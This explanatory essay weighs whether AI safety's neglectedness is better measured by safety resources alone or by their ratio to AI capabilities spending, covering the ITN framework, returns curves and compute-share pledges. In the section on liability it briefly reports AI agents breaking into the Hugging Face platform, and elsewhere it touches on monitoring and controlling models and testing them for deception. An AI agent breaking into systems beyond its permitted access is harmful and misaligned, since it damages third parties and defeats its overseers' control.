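# Absolute and relative measures of how neglected AI safety is

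## What neglectedness is and why it matters for choosing causes

Neglectedness is a measure of how few resources go to a problem. Donors and career advisers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, consider it alongside importance and tractability when they choose which problems to work on. They reason that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so an extra person or dollar achieves more when few resources have already gone to it. They apply this idea to AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. How neglected AI safety appears depends on whether one counts only the resources that go to safety work or compares them with the far larger sums spent on making AI more capable.

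The attention a problem receives can be far out of proportion to the need. *Strategic Cause Selection*, a guide from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the example of cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. The funder prefers the less crowded cause when all else is equal, but over the last decade it has come to put more weight on importance, and it will enter a crowded field if the problem is large enough.

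### From a checklist to a formula

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework began as a set of informal questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) proposed asking of every cause what the problem is, what interventions are possible and who else is working on it. He was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities" they offered.

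A year later Karnofsky, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, defined the three criteria for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory, and tractability was the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness, the reverse of neglectedness, was the share of existing advocacy that pushed for similar goals. By this definition, opposing advocates do not make a cause more crowded. They count under tractability, where Karnofsky asks whether the status quo is too entrenched to overcome. He thought that he could judge all three criteria only coarsely and that they overlapped, since gaps in existing efforts, for instance, are also a reason to hope that a newcomer could change things.

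The formula came from separate work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the benefit of each extra dollar as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total invested so far, and k is a constant that reflects how easy the problem is to solve. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three informal criteria, but the three terms matched them, which he took as some evidence that the informal model was sound.

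80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, later published a version in which each factor is a ratio. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the movement's main discussion site, credits this version to Cotton-Barratt as well.

| Factor | Plain question | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How good would it be to solve the problem? | good done / % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much would more resources solve? | % of the problem solved / % increase in resources |
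| Neglectedness | How much does one more dollar add to what is already there? | % increase in resources / extra dollar |

When we multiply the three factors, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the marginal value of a dollar, meaning the good an extra dollar does given what people are already spending.

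### Where 1/R comes from

Let R stand for the resources that go to a problem, p(R) for the fraction of the problem that those resources solve, and V for the good that a full solution would do. The total good is V × p(R), and one more dollar adds V × dp/dR. A small change in the natural logarithm of R equals the proportional change in R, that is, dR/R. The chain rule then gives

dp/dR = (dp/d log R) × (1/R)

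The first term on the right is tractability, the extra fraction solved for a given proportional increase in resources. The second is neglectedness, 1/R, which is larger for fields with fewer resources. For example, a $1 million grant adds 10% to a field that has $10 million but 0.1% to a field that has $1 billion.

The equation holds for any smooth curve p(R). *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) describes it as assumption-free and therefore uninformative about the prospects for future work. Making a prediction requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, usually that tractability stays constant as R grows. In that case p(R) rises with log R, every doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem, and marginal value is proportional to 1/R. These logarithmic returns are one form of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of resources achieves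 less than the one before.

Suppose two fields are equally important and tractable, but one has 100 people and the other has 1,000. If doubling the staff of either field would solve another 7% of its problem, tractability is 0.07 divided by log 2 (0.693), or about 0.10. One more person then solves about 0.10/100, or 0.1%, of the problem in the smaller field and about 0.10/1,000, or 0.01%, in the larger one. The newcomer to the smaller field does ten times as much good because that field needs only 100 recruits to solve its next 7%, while the larger one needs 1,000. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* builds the same ratio into a scoring table, which gives a field with 100 full-time staff 8 points for neglectedness and a field with 1,000 staff 6 points. A gap of two points means a factor of ten.

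This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two problems are equally important and tractable. If the larger field's problem were ten times as important, the two newcomers would do equal good. If doubling the smaller field solved only 0.5% of its problem, while doubling the larger still solved 7%, the larger field would be the better choice even if the two problems were equally important.

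### Why returns diminish, and how fast

Extra spending on a cause tends to achieve less as the cause receives more funding. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) illustrates this with malaria nets. The first nets go to the places with the most malaria. Later nets protect people at lower risk, so each prevents fewer cases, and once almost everyone has a net, further spending achieves almost nothing.

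This explains why returns fall, but the tenfold gap in the example above requires them to fall at a particular rate. Cotton-Barratt offered two arguments for the logarithmic curve in 2014. One concerns a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt supposes that the problem is solved completely once total spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Each doubling of z adds the same amount to that chance. If z has been spent without success, the chance that the next unit brings success is 1/(z × log(y/z)). The Pareto distribution, another way to model ignorance, gives a constant divided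 by z, so both results include the factor 1/z.

Cotton-Barratt used this to build a rule for quick estimates when other funders are also active, replacing the total spent to date with annual spending. For fusion, he assumed spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times what it had spent so far. Each extra dollar then produces 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22, of benefit, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. An error of a factor of ten in annual spending changes the answer by the same factor, but even a bad guess about difficulty seldom changes it by more than a factor of ten or so, because difficulty enters only through the logarithm.

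The other argument concerns a whole field with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each order of magnitude holds about as many problems, and so about as much benefit, as the one before it, but takes ten times the resources to get through. Returns over the field are then roughly logarithmic. Marginal returns fall more slowly if researchers work on all the problems at once. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4 as total resources went from 1,000 to 2,000 units, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. He also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, which matters for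 a field as young as AI safety.

Funders do not always use the logarithmic curve either. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024), Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used a flatter curve for GiveWell's spending, with marginal value proportional to 1/R^0.375. On that curve, a tenfold increase in resources cuts marginal value by a factor of about 2.4, so the 100-person field in the example would lose most of its advantage.

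Neglectedness may not predict marginal value when comparing different problems. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee that it does. Diminishing returns make additional resources less valuable as a given problem receives more of them, but a problem with few resources can still be less rewarding at the margin than another with many, because their returns may start at quite different levels and diminish at different rates.

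### Three meanings of the word

Part of the confusion about neglectedness comes from the word itself. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguished three definitions in circulation:

- Good opportunities remain, so that added resources would lead to more promising work.
- You care about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars are at work on the problem.

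R in the formula counts resources, so the formula treats a cause as neglected when few people or dollars go to it. A donor, however, wants to know whether good opportunities remain. Oesterheld holds that the other two senses of neglectedness matter only as proxies for remaining opportunities, and that people use them because they are easier to measure. To infer remaining opportunities from a headcount, one has to know the scale and shape of the returns curve, and he considers this step difficult. In the formula, tractability accounts for this step. Anyone who knew tractability exactly would already know nearly everything the framework is supposed to help estimate, and Oesterheld doubts that people apply the three factors in this idealised way.

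Paul Christiano set out a separate argument for judging neglectedness relative to how much you care about a problem in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). Suppose that your preferences resemble society's except that you value some outcome K times as much. If society spends roughly in line with its own values, it values what its last dollar buys there as much as what its last dollar buys elsewhere, while you value it K times as much. In this case, spending is low because society values the outcome less than you do. 80,000 Hours draws on this argument when it cautions that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons, since funders may also stay away because there is little anyone can do.

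Neglectedness also depends on which resources are counted in R. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning people and money deliberately aimed at the problem. Indirect effort can also matter. In its example, few institutes try to prevent ageing as such, but biomedical research in general is enormous and probably accounts for most of the progress. 80,000 Hours adjusts for such indirect effort under solvability, its name for tractability, reasoning that doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem on which others are already making progress. It adds that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, since defining the problem narrowly for one and broadly for the other makes the comparison unreliable.

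### AI safety beside AI capabilities

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more capable, such as by training stronger models and finding better training methods. AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and looking for ways to make them act as their developers intend. The same companies often do both, and people disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

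The AI safety field is small but has grown, while the AI industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Absolute neglectedness counts only the people, money and computing power that go to safety. Growth has made safety less neglected by this measure, and EA Forum's *Neglectedness* lists a 2022 post titled "Is AI safety still neglected?" Relative neglectedness is measured by the ratio of safety resources to capabilities resources, so safety could double and still become more neglected if spending on capabilities tripled in the same period. Others would instead compare safety spending with how much the problem requires.

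## The case for counting safety resources alone

Leaving out capabilities spending fits 80,000 Hours' definition of neglectedness, because a company that buys chips to train a larger model is not tackling AI risk. The main argument for the absolute count is about why returns diminish, since a definition alone doesn't justify the choice of measure.

### Opportunities that earlier workers have used up

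The first people to enter a field take its best projects. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to common mistakes in using the ITN framework, plots this as a curve of progress against total investment. Only work on the field's own projects moves the field along the curve. When a safety team builds a good test for whether a model deceives its users, the next team has to find another project. An AI company spending $10 billion on a data centre does not complete any of the safety field's projects.

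Suppose safety spending rises from $100 million to $200 million a year while capabilities spending rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. Safety spending falls from 1% of capabilities spending to 0.2%, so safety is five times as neglected as before when measured by the ratio. But because safety spending has doubled, an extra dollar for safety achieves half as much as it did before, assuming logarithmic returns and no change in importance or tractability. A donor who relied on the ratio would have expected it to achieve five times as much.

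*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of 80,000 Hours' framework, argues that returns diminish more slowly when a problem needs more work, because there are more sub-problems at each level of difficulty. For example, building a robust system of global governance would absorb far more effort before the easy tasks ran out than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis would. Groundwork can also raise returns, since researchers may need years to learn which projects are good. AI safety is a young field and may be a very large problem, so both points suggest that the marginal value of work on it may fall more slowly than 1/R. Neither point is a reason to count capabilities spending, because the number of good safety projects left still depends on how many there were at the start and how many have been done.

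The same essay raises the harder case of problems that yield almost nothing until someone finishes them. A vaccine is one example, and safe AI could be another if any small error in the design led to disaster. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, whether it comes early or late. Cotton-Barratt's fusion example is also all-or-nothing, but its marginal value still falls roughly as 1/z because nobody knows how much work the problem needs.

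Returns can even rise for a while. Saulius Šimčikas argued in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) that the first people in a very new cause have to do setup work, so the most neglected causes may not be the best. Feng, writing in 2026, holds that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. He gives the example of solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, so a crowded field may still be on the steep part of its curve. Returns can't rise forever, because the chance of a catastrophe can't fall below zero. Most of the setup work for AI safety as a whole has probably been done, but some of its newer branches may still need it.

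### One scale for malaria, pandemics and AI

A donor with a million dollars may be choosing between AI safety, pandemic preparedness and malaria nets. Dollars and full-time staff mean roughly the same thing in all three fields, so the donor can compare them on one scale. 80,000 Hours made this kind of comparison in 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, it rated AI risk, the highest of its ten areas, more than a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, the lowest. That is a gap of more than six points on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. The scores are out of date, but 80,000 Hours could not have produced them using a ratio of safety to capabilities spending, because malaria prevention has no equivalent of capabilities spending.

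Any cause also looks underfunded next to some richer one. *Everything is neglected* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a cause with the other options the donor is seriously considering, as specifically as possible. A donor interested in climate change might compare food systems with clean energy. The essay's reason is that charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a dollar raised by one charity usually comes from another's budget.

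Comparing two fields in the same unit can still be unfair. *ITN 201* warns against using a slice of spending, such as one country or one year, that represents one field better than another. This matters for AI safety because the field has grown quickly. Suppose two fields each spend $100 million this year. If one has doubled its spending every year, it has spent about $200 million in total. If the other has spent the same amount every year for fifty years, it has spent $5 billion, so it has used up opportunities that took 25 times as much money to fund.

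People can also disagree about what to count. In an extreme example from the discussion below *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a 2023 post by Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn, one participant noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022. Since Alphabet presumably does not want to end the world, the participant argued, one could count all of that as AI safety spending. AI safety would then receive about as much as official development aid, which was nearly $200 billion a year. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that only a tiny fraction of staff at such companies worked on alignment and that total safety spending was a few hundred million dollars. He judged AI risk and global poverty to be broadly similar in scale, each equivalent to hundreds of millions of deaths over the century. If safety spending was $300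 million, the aid budget was more than 600 times as large. That gap would remain very large even if the safety figure were off by a factor of two or three, but counting everything Alphabet spends would eliminate it.

### Where the growing danger belongs

People usually include capabilities spending in neglectedness on the grounds that it makes AI more dangerous. Defenders of the absolute count accept that it may, but they put the danger under importance. *ITN 201* uses a curve whose maximum height depends on importance, and neglectedness is the field's position along it. More dangerous AI raises the whole curve without moving the safety field back towards the start.

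Suppose that capabilities spending grows tenfold and that this doubles the chance of a catastrophe. Importance doubles, so an extra safety dollar does twice as much good as before. Someone who also measures neglectedness by the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending would multiply this by ten and conclude that the dollar does twenty times as much good, which counts the growth in capabilities twice. 80,000 Hours lists double counting among the problems with the informal version of its framework.

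The argument rules out counting the danger twice, but evaluators could still leave it out altogether. For example, an evaluator who estimated importance in 2020 and never revised the figure would miss the effect of six years of capabilities growth. The argument also doesn't show that capabilities spending affects only the danger, since it could change tractability too.

Absolute counts also mislead when importance and neglectedness refer to different problems. An evaluator might measure importance by all the harm AI could do and neglectedness by the number of technical alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This assumes that alignment research could solve the whole problem, but *ITN 201* doubts that any amount of it could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. To avoid this mismatch, the evaluator can pick the kind of work first and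 then count only the harm it could prevent.

### How much money a larger problem merits

A field can become less neglected and still deserve more money. The EA Forum thread "Is AI safety still neglected?" (2022) contains a short argument for this. One participant supposed that AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biorisk, here meaning the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, and that returns are logarithmic. AI safety should then receive ten times the resources. With equal tractability, the value of the next dollar is proportional to importance divided by resources, so donors should keep favouring AI safety until

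10 / R(AI safety) = 1 / R(biorisk)

which happens when R(AI safety) is ten times R(biorisk).

Participants in a later EA Forum thread, "What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?" (2023), put spending in 2022 at roughly $300 million for AI safety and $1 billion for the most severe biological risks. On those figures and the same assumptions, a dollar for AI safety did about 33 times as much good as a dollar for biorisk, because AI safety was assumed to be 10 times as important and biorisk received about 3.3 times as much money. If AI safety spending had grown to $1 billion, AI safety would no longer have been the more neglected of the two, but its next dollar would still have done ten times as much good. If biorisk spending stayed the same, an extra dollar would do equal good in either field once AI safety spending reached $10 billion, or $100 billion if AI safety were a hundred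 times as important.

The tenfold rule assumes a logarithmic curve, on which marginal value falls as 1/R, where R is the resources a field receives. If marginal value instead falls as 1/R^0.375, the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's spending, AI safety should receive about 460 times as much as biorisk before the next dollar does equal good in both. If marginal value falls as 1/R², AI safety should receive only about three times as much.

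Participants in the 2023 thread also described what the field would look like if it were clearly not neglected. One compared it to the campaign against climate change or to the American military. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Tens of thousands of people might work on strategy and law alone, and many more on particular technologies, most of them because it was their job. There would be backup plans, as geoengineering is for climate change, and the world would seem at least plausibly on track. The same participant noted that people often have a far lower bar in mind, which is met once AI safety is no longer so neglected that it is the best cause for everyone regardless of their skills.

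Another answer set the threshold at having promising solutions ready in time. A reply objected that this was tractability and that neglectedness should mean only the resources invested. Anyone who uses the absolute count must take this position to be consistent, because whether the field is on track is part of comparing spending with need. Shulman cautioned that publicity is not a resource either. Covid-19 brought pandemics enormous attention, but Congress still rejected the Biden administration's proposal for pandemic prevention.

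### Whether other funders already choose well

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues more fully that funders may have good reasons to stay away. It considers a case where all other donors share your values and know what you know. These donors move money to whichever cause does the most good per dollar, until the next dollar does equal good in every funded cause. If returns are logarithmic, they give ten times as much to a problem that is ten times as important, as in the biorisk example. The smaller problem is then ten times as neglected, even though the next dollar does no more good there. Causes that receive nothing are the most neglected, but they are unfunded because a dollar would do less good there than in the funded causes.

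Real donors are not like this, but a weaker form of the objection still applies. The post models marginal value as (a + u) × n, where n is neglectedness, a is the importance and tractability that you can see, and u is the part that you cannot. If others gave at random, a small field would be as likely to have a high u as a low one, and n would be as useful as the simple formula implies. But if others can see part of u and give accordingly, low funding is a sign that u is low, and n is a weaker predictor of marginal value. Controlling for your own estimates of importance and tractability does not help, because those estimates leave out u. In the ITN framework, neglected problems should then tend to have lower tractability scores. 80,000 Hours' tractability scores were nearly constant across problems, so they barely offset differences in neglectedness in the final ranking.

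The natural reply is that other funders choose badly. *Against neglectedness* gives some evidence for this. Of the 76 charities on a list of British animal charities, it counted only four that appeared to focus on factory farming. It also notes that some climate activists promote nuclear power while others campaign against it, so they cannot all be spending their money well. But the reply supports the absolute count less than it first appears to. Funders who choose badly may well have overlooked a good small field, but they may also have passed over many good projects in a large one. The essay draws the second conclusion and urges people not to dismiss climate change for being crowded.

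There is reason to doubt that AI safety funders, as a group, have found the best use for each dollar. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field began and grew, finds that money and research attention almost never arrive together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while money for governance ran ahead of publications. Venture capitalists, who expect a financial return, have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Some research needs little grant money, so this uneven pattern does not prove that anyone chose wrongly, but it is a reason for donors to ask why a particular area is small.

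### Empty subfields in a crowded field

A single total for AI safety can hide areas where hardly anyone works. Linsefors and Amber Dawn propose counting the resources that go to each solution instead of each problem. In their example, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small part of this goes to finding food sources that could survive without sunlight.

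*AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review Dickens wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies similar reasoning within AI safety. By quick estimates, work to get safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as safety research, and work on how AI will affect animals receives less than 5% of AI safety resources. Dickens supposes there is a 20% chance that AI aligned with human values will not be good for animals. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to investment, a problem with 20% of the importance and 5% of the money offers four times as much value per dollar. That figure assumes that a bad outcome for animals would be as serious as the harm the rest of the field is trying to prevent, and that money would be equally effective against it. Dickens thinks the animal problem is probably less important than human extinction, which would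 reduce the advantage.

An empty subfield may be empty for a reason. A commenter who works in biotechnology gave the example of a company that makes biosensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. The company has almost no competitors if one counts only aptamer biosensors, but many if one counts every company that sells tests for the same purpose. Judging whether a subfield is empty also takes knowledge of the field. Linsefors and Amber Dawn named rainforest protection as a neglected response to climate change, but another commenter replied that natural solutions of that kind are among the best-funded causes in climate philanthropy.

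People also disagree about how much a donor gains by searching within a field. Shulman argued that most of the advantage of malaria nets comes from helping the global poor at all. GiveWell's figures, as he recalled them, made cash for poor people about 100 times as valuable as extra consumption in rich countries, and nets more than 1,000 times as valuable. On those figures, the choice of cause multiplies a donation's value by about 100, and choosing nets over cash multiplies it by about ten more. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also thought that problems differ more than solutions do, though he accepted that a great solution to a second-tier problem could beat an average solution to a top one.

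Defenders of the absolute count can accept all of this and apply the count to smaller units, as long as they reduce importance in proportion. Otherwise they could make any cause look neglected by dividing it into small enough parts. Shulman used the example of a programme of cash payments across a country of a billion people. Payments in a town of a thousand people are a million times as neglected as the national programme, but they do a millionth as much good, so the two factors cancel.

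## The case for measuring safety against capabilities spending

A count of safety resources alone is the same whether AI companies spend $1 billion or $1 trillion on more capable systems. Many people who worry about AI think this leaves out something important, so they judge neglect by the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending. They give four independent arguments. First, capabilities spending creates the danger and determines how much time there is to deal with it. Second, both kinds of work use the same researchers and chips. Third, a lopsided ratio suggests that companies do not bear the consequences of the risks they take. Fourth, doubling safety spending costs far less than shrinking capabilities spending.

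### A race against a deadline

Safety researchers have to finish their work before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to need it, and capabilities spending gets that system built sooner. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, makes this argument about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. It warns that faster progress would leave less time to prepare defences against threats such as engineered viruses, and that companies' methods for monitoring and controlling their own models could fall further behind. The deadline may be close, since leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

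A stripped-down race shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose that building the dangerous system takes M researcher-years of work and that C researchers are working on it, so it arrives in M/C years. Making it safe takes N researcher-years, and S researchers are working on that, so they finish in N/S years. They finish in time if

N/S < M/C, or equivalently S/C > N/M

If an AI system takes 1 million researcher-years to build and 100,000 people are working on it, it arrives in ten years. If making it safe takes 5,000 researcher-years, 500 safety researchers would finish just in time. If the capabilities workforce doubles, the system arrives in five years, and finishing the safety work by then takes 1,000 safety researchers. The required number of safety researchers has doubled, but the required ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is still 1 to 200.

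The level of the safety-to-capabilities spending ratio is hard to interpret because nobody knows N/M. Making AI safe might take twice as much work as making it capable, or a millionth as much, so a spending ratio of 1 to 1,000 could mean that safety is far behind or comfortably ahead. Changes in the spending ratio are more informative. If it falls by half while N/M stays the same, safety work has become less likely to finish in time.

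The race analogy also requires the deadline to move in proportion to capabilities spending, and it may not. If ten times the spending only halves the time left, the safety workforce has to double to keep up, but someone going by the ratio would conclude that it had to grow tenfold. The evidence on acceleration is mixed. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models started a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

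### The same researchers and chips

A company cannot use the same chip at the same time to train a larger model and to look for deception in an existing one. Safety and capabilities teams also recruit from the same pool of machine-learning researchers. The Institute for Progress describes talent and compute (computing power) at the leading companies as scarce, and suggests that companies could move both from their riskiest automated research to safety problems. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, says that many ways of slowing AI development would leave companies with spare chips, which they could use to serve customers or to study the risks of their own systems.

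Competition for chips may matter more as AI does more of the research. The Institute for Progress describes an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety in which the company's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%, each in five to seven days. A company that can use chips to do safety research in this way can no longer blame a small safety effort on a shortage of trained people, because it has chosen to use the chips for something else.

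Not everyone accepts that safety and capabilities work compete. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying in September 2026 that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Over several years he may be partly right, since demand for more capable AI also pays for new chip factories, and safety researchers can buy some of the chips. Within one company in a given month, though, safety teams cannot use the chips that go to training. The argument from shared inputs is therefore much stronger inside a company than across the economy.

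### Costs that fall on other people

A company that builds more capable AI keeps much of the profit, but if its system causes a catastrophe, the rest of the world suffers most of the loss. Economists call such a cost an externality. Some supporters of safety research compare capabilities work to burning fossil fuels, which also benefits the user and harms everyone else. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions whose costs the American people bear. Pascal proposed legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

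Pascal was not talking about spending ratios, but a little economics makes the connection. Suppose a company divides a fixed budget between capabilities, C, and safety, S, with logarithmic returns on both sides. Capabilities are worth v × log C, to the company and to the world alike. Safety spending reduces the world's expected loss by w × log S, and the company bears a fraction b of that loss. The company does best for itself by choosing

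S/C = b × w/v

while the best choice for the world is w/v. The company's ratio is too low by exactly the factor b. If the world would want $1 of safety for every $2 of capabilities, a company that bears a tenth of the loss will spend $1 for every $20. Its safety share, the fraction of the combined budget that goes to safety, will be about 5% when it should be a third.

A low ratio does not by itself show that a company is ignoring other people's losses. A company that bore the whole loss would also choose a ratio of 1 to 20 if safety spending reduced the loss only a tenth as much, so the low ratio may reflect a correct judgment that more safety work would achieve little. To rule out that explanation, an outsider needs separate evidence that b, the company's share of the loss, is small.

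Some of that evidence suggests the opposite, because lawsuits make companies bear more of the harm they cause. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a company can lose no more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so liability is weakest for the disasters that most worry AI safety funders. Competition further weakens companies' incentive to prevent harm. The Institute for Progress warns that pressure to stay at the frontier could draw them away from investing in better monitoring and control. These are good reasons to think b is well below one for the worst outcomes, though the ratio does not prove it.

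### Doubling the small side

The last argument usually comes up in online debates about whether to slow AI down. If the world spends $300 million a year on safety and $300 billion on capabilities, campaigners could double the ratio of safety to capabilities spending by adding $300 million to safety or by removing $150 billion from capabilities, which is 500 times as much money. People who make this argument conclude that safety researchers should worry less about slightly advancing capabilities, because a contribution that is large for a small field makes almost no difference to a huge one.

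The same reasoning applies to recruitment. If 100 people move from a capabilities workforce of 100,000 to a safety workforce of 1,000, the safety workforce grows by 10% and the capabilities workforce shrinks by 0.1%. If returns are logarithmic on both sides, nearly all the benefit comes from the larger safety workforce.

For a donor, however, this argument supports the absolute count. If the goal is to raise the logarithm of the ratio of safety spending (S) to capabilities spending (C), which is log S − log C, one more dollar for safety raises it by about 1/S, whatever the value of C. The capabilities budget is so large that trying to reduce it by spending money is hopeless, but its size does not affect what a gift to safety achieves.

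A few companies make most of the advances at the frontier, so their leaders, or a government, could also slow capabilities progress without anyone matching the companies' budgets. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a temporary pause with little preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Doubling the safety field may also be harder than its small size suggests, because new researchers need experienced people to train them, and money cannot produce those people quickly.

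### Ice cream and other rich neighbours

The main objection to any ratio of this kind is the point in *Everything is neglected* that every field can be compared with a richer one. Commercial markets are usually richer than anything in charity. Ice cream alone takes in $15 billion a year in the United States, 50 times the $300 million for safety in the example above. Campaigners can therefore make a field look underfunded or well funded by choosing what to compare it with. The essay points out that clean energy looks underfunded beside university education and well funded beside farmed animals.

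The reply is that capabilities spending, unlike spending on ice cream or nearly anything else, affects both how dangerous AI is and the resources available to safety researchers. If companies stopped training more capable models, the danger would grow more slowly, and safety researchers would have more time and access to more chips.

That shows that capabilities spending is relevant, but not what the ratio should be. A car company can spend far more on engines than on brakes and still sell safe cars, because good brakes may take less work. Someone who presents a large figure alongside a small one still has to explain how the large one affects the decision.

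The essay advises comparing a cause with the real alternatives. By that standard, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending is relevant to anyone who divides a budget between the two. For a manager at an AI company with a thousand chips to assign, for example, capabilities work is the main alternative to safety work. The ratio is not relevant to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because that donor is not considering a gift to a capabilities team.

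### Pledges and proposals for a fixed share

A percentage is a convenient rule for such people because they don't have to recalculate it as the company grows. In the model of the company above, the best ratio for the world is w/v, which doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A company that ought to spend a third of $1 billion on safety ought to spend a third of $10 billion too. This assumes that w and v stay the same. If more capable systems are more dangerous, w rises and the share should rise with it, but if safety needs only a fixed amount of work, the share can fall as budgets grow.

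OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Because the promise covered only compute secured by mid-2023, OpenAI could keep it and still give the team only 2% of its total compute if that total later grew tenfold.

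OpenAI did not keep its promise even on those terms, according to people who knew the team's work. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. Jeremy Kahn, who spoke to about half a dozen people for *Fortune* that month, reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He also reported that the company had never clearly explained how it would calculate the 20%. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise while it was in force.

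In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, or at least $1 for every $2 spent on everything else. Their broad list of research needs includes honest and understandable AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to make society more resilient. The fraction is a judgement about priorities, and the paper does not derive it from an estimate of how much work safety will take.

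The AI Futures Project has set out the most detailed scheme. It would require each leading US company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The large share for customers would let companies keep earning money while their capabilities work slowed. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of that compute on capabilities instead, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. For now it recommends a pilot with a minimum between 5% and 20%.

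These percentages are hard to compare because they refer to different totals. Take a company with 100 units of compute that uses 70 for customers and 30 for research and development. If the *Science* paper's third applied to compute, it would be 10 of those 30 units. A fifth of all the compute, which many people remember as OpenAI's pledge, would be 20 units. The AI Futures Project's 25% would be 25 units, five times the 5 units left for capabilities.

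The AI Futures Project acknowledges weaknesses in its plan. It expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and companies know far more than a regulator about which is which. The plan would therefore require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute, so that a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the results with its competitors. But the more a company has to publish, the less willing it will be to use its best code and methods in safety experiments, and the results may then tell researchers less about the systems that matter. To reduce this problem, the group would allow exceptions for code that reveals how a model is built and let researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions. Its modelling still assumes that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent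 on capabilities, which would double the capabilities effort that the plan allows.

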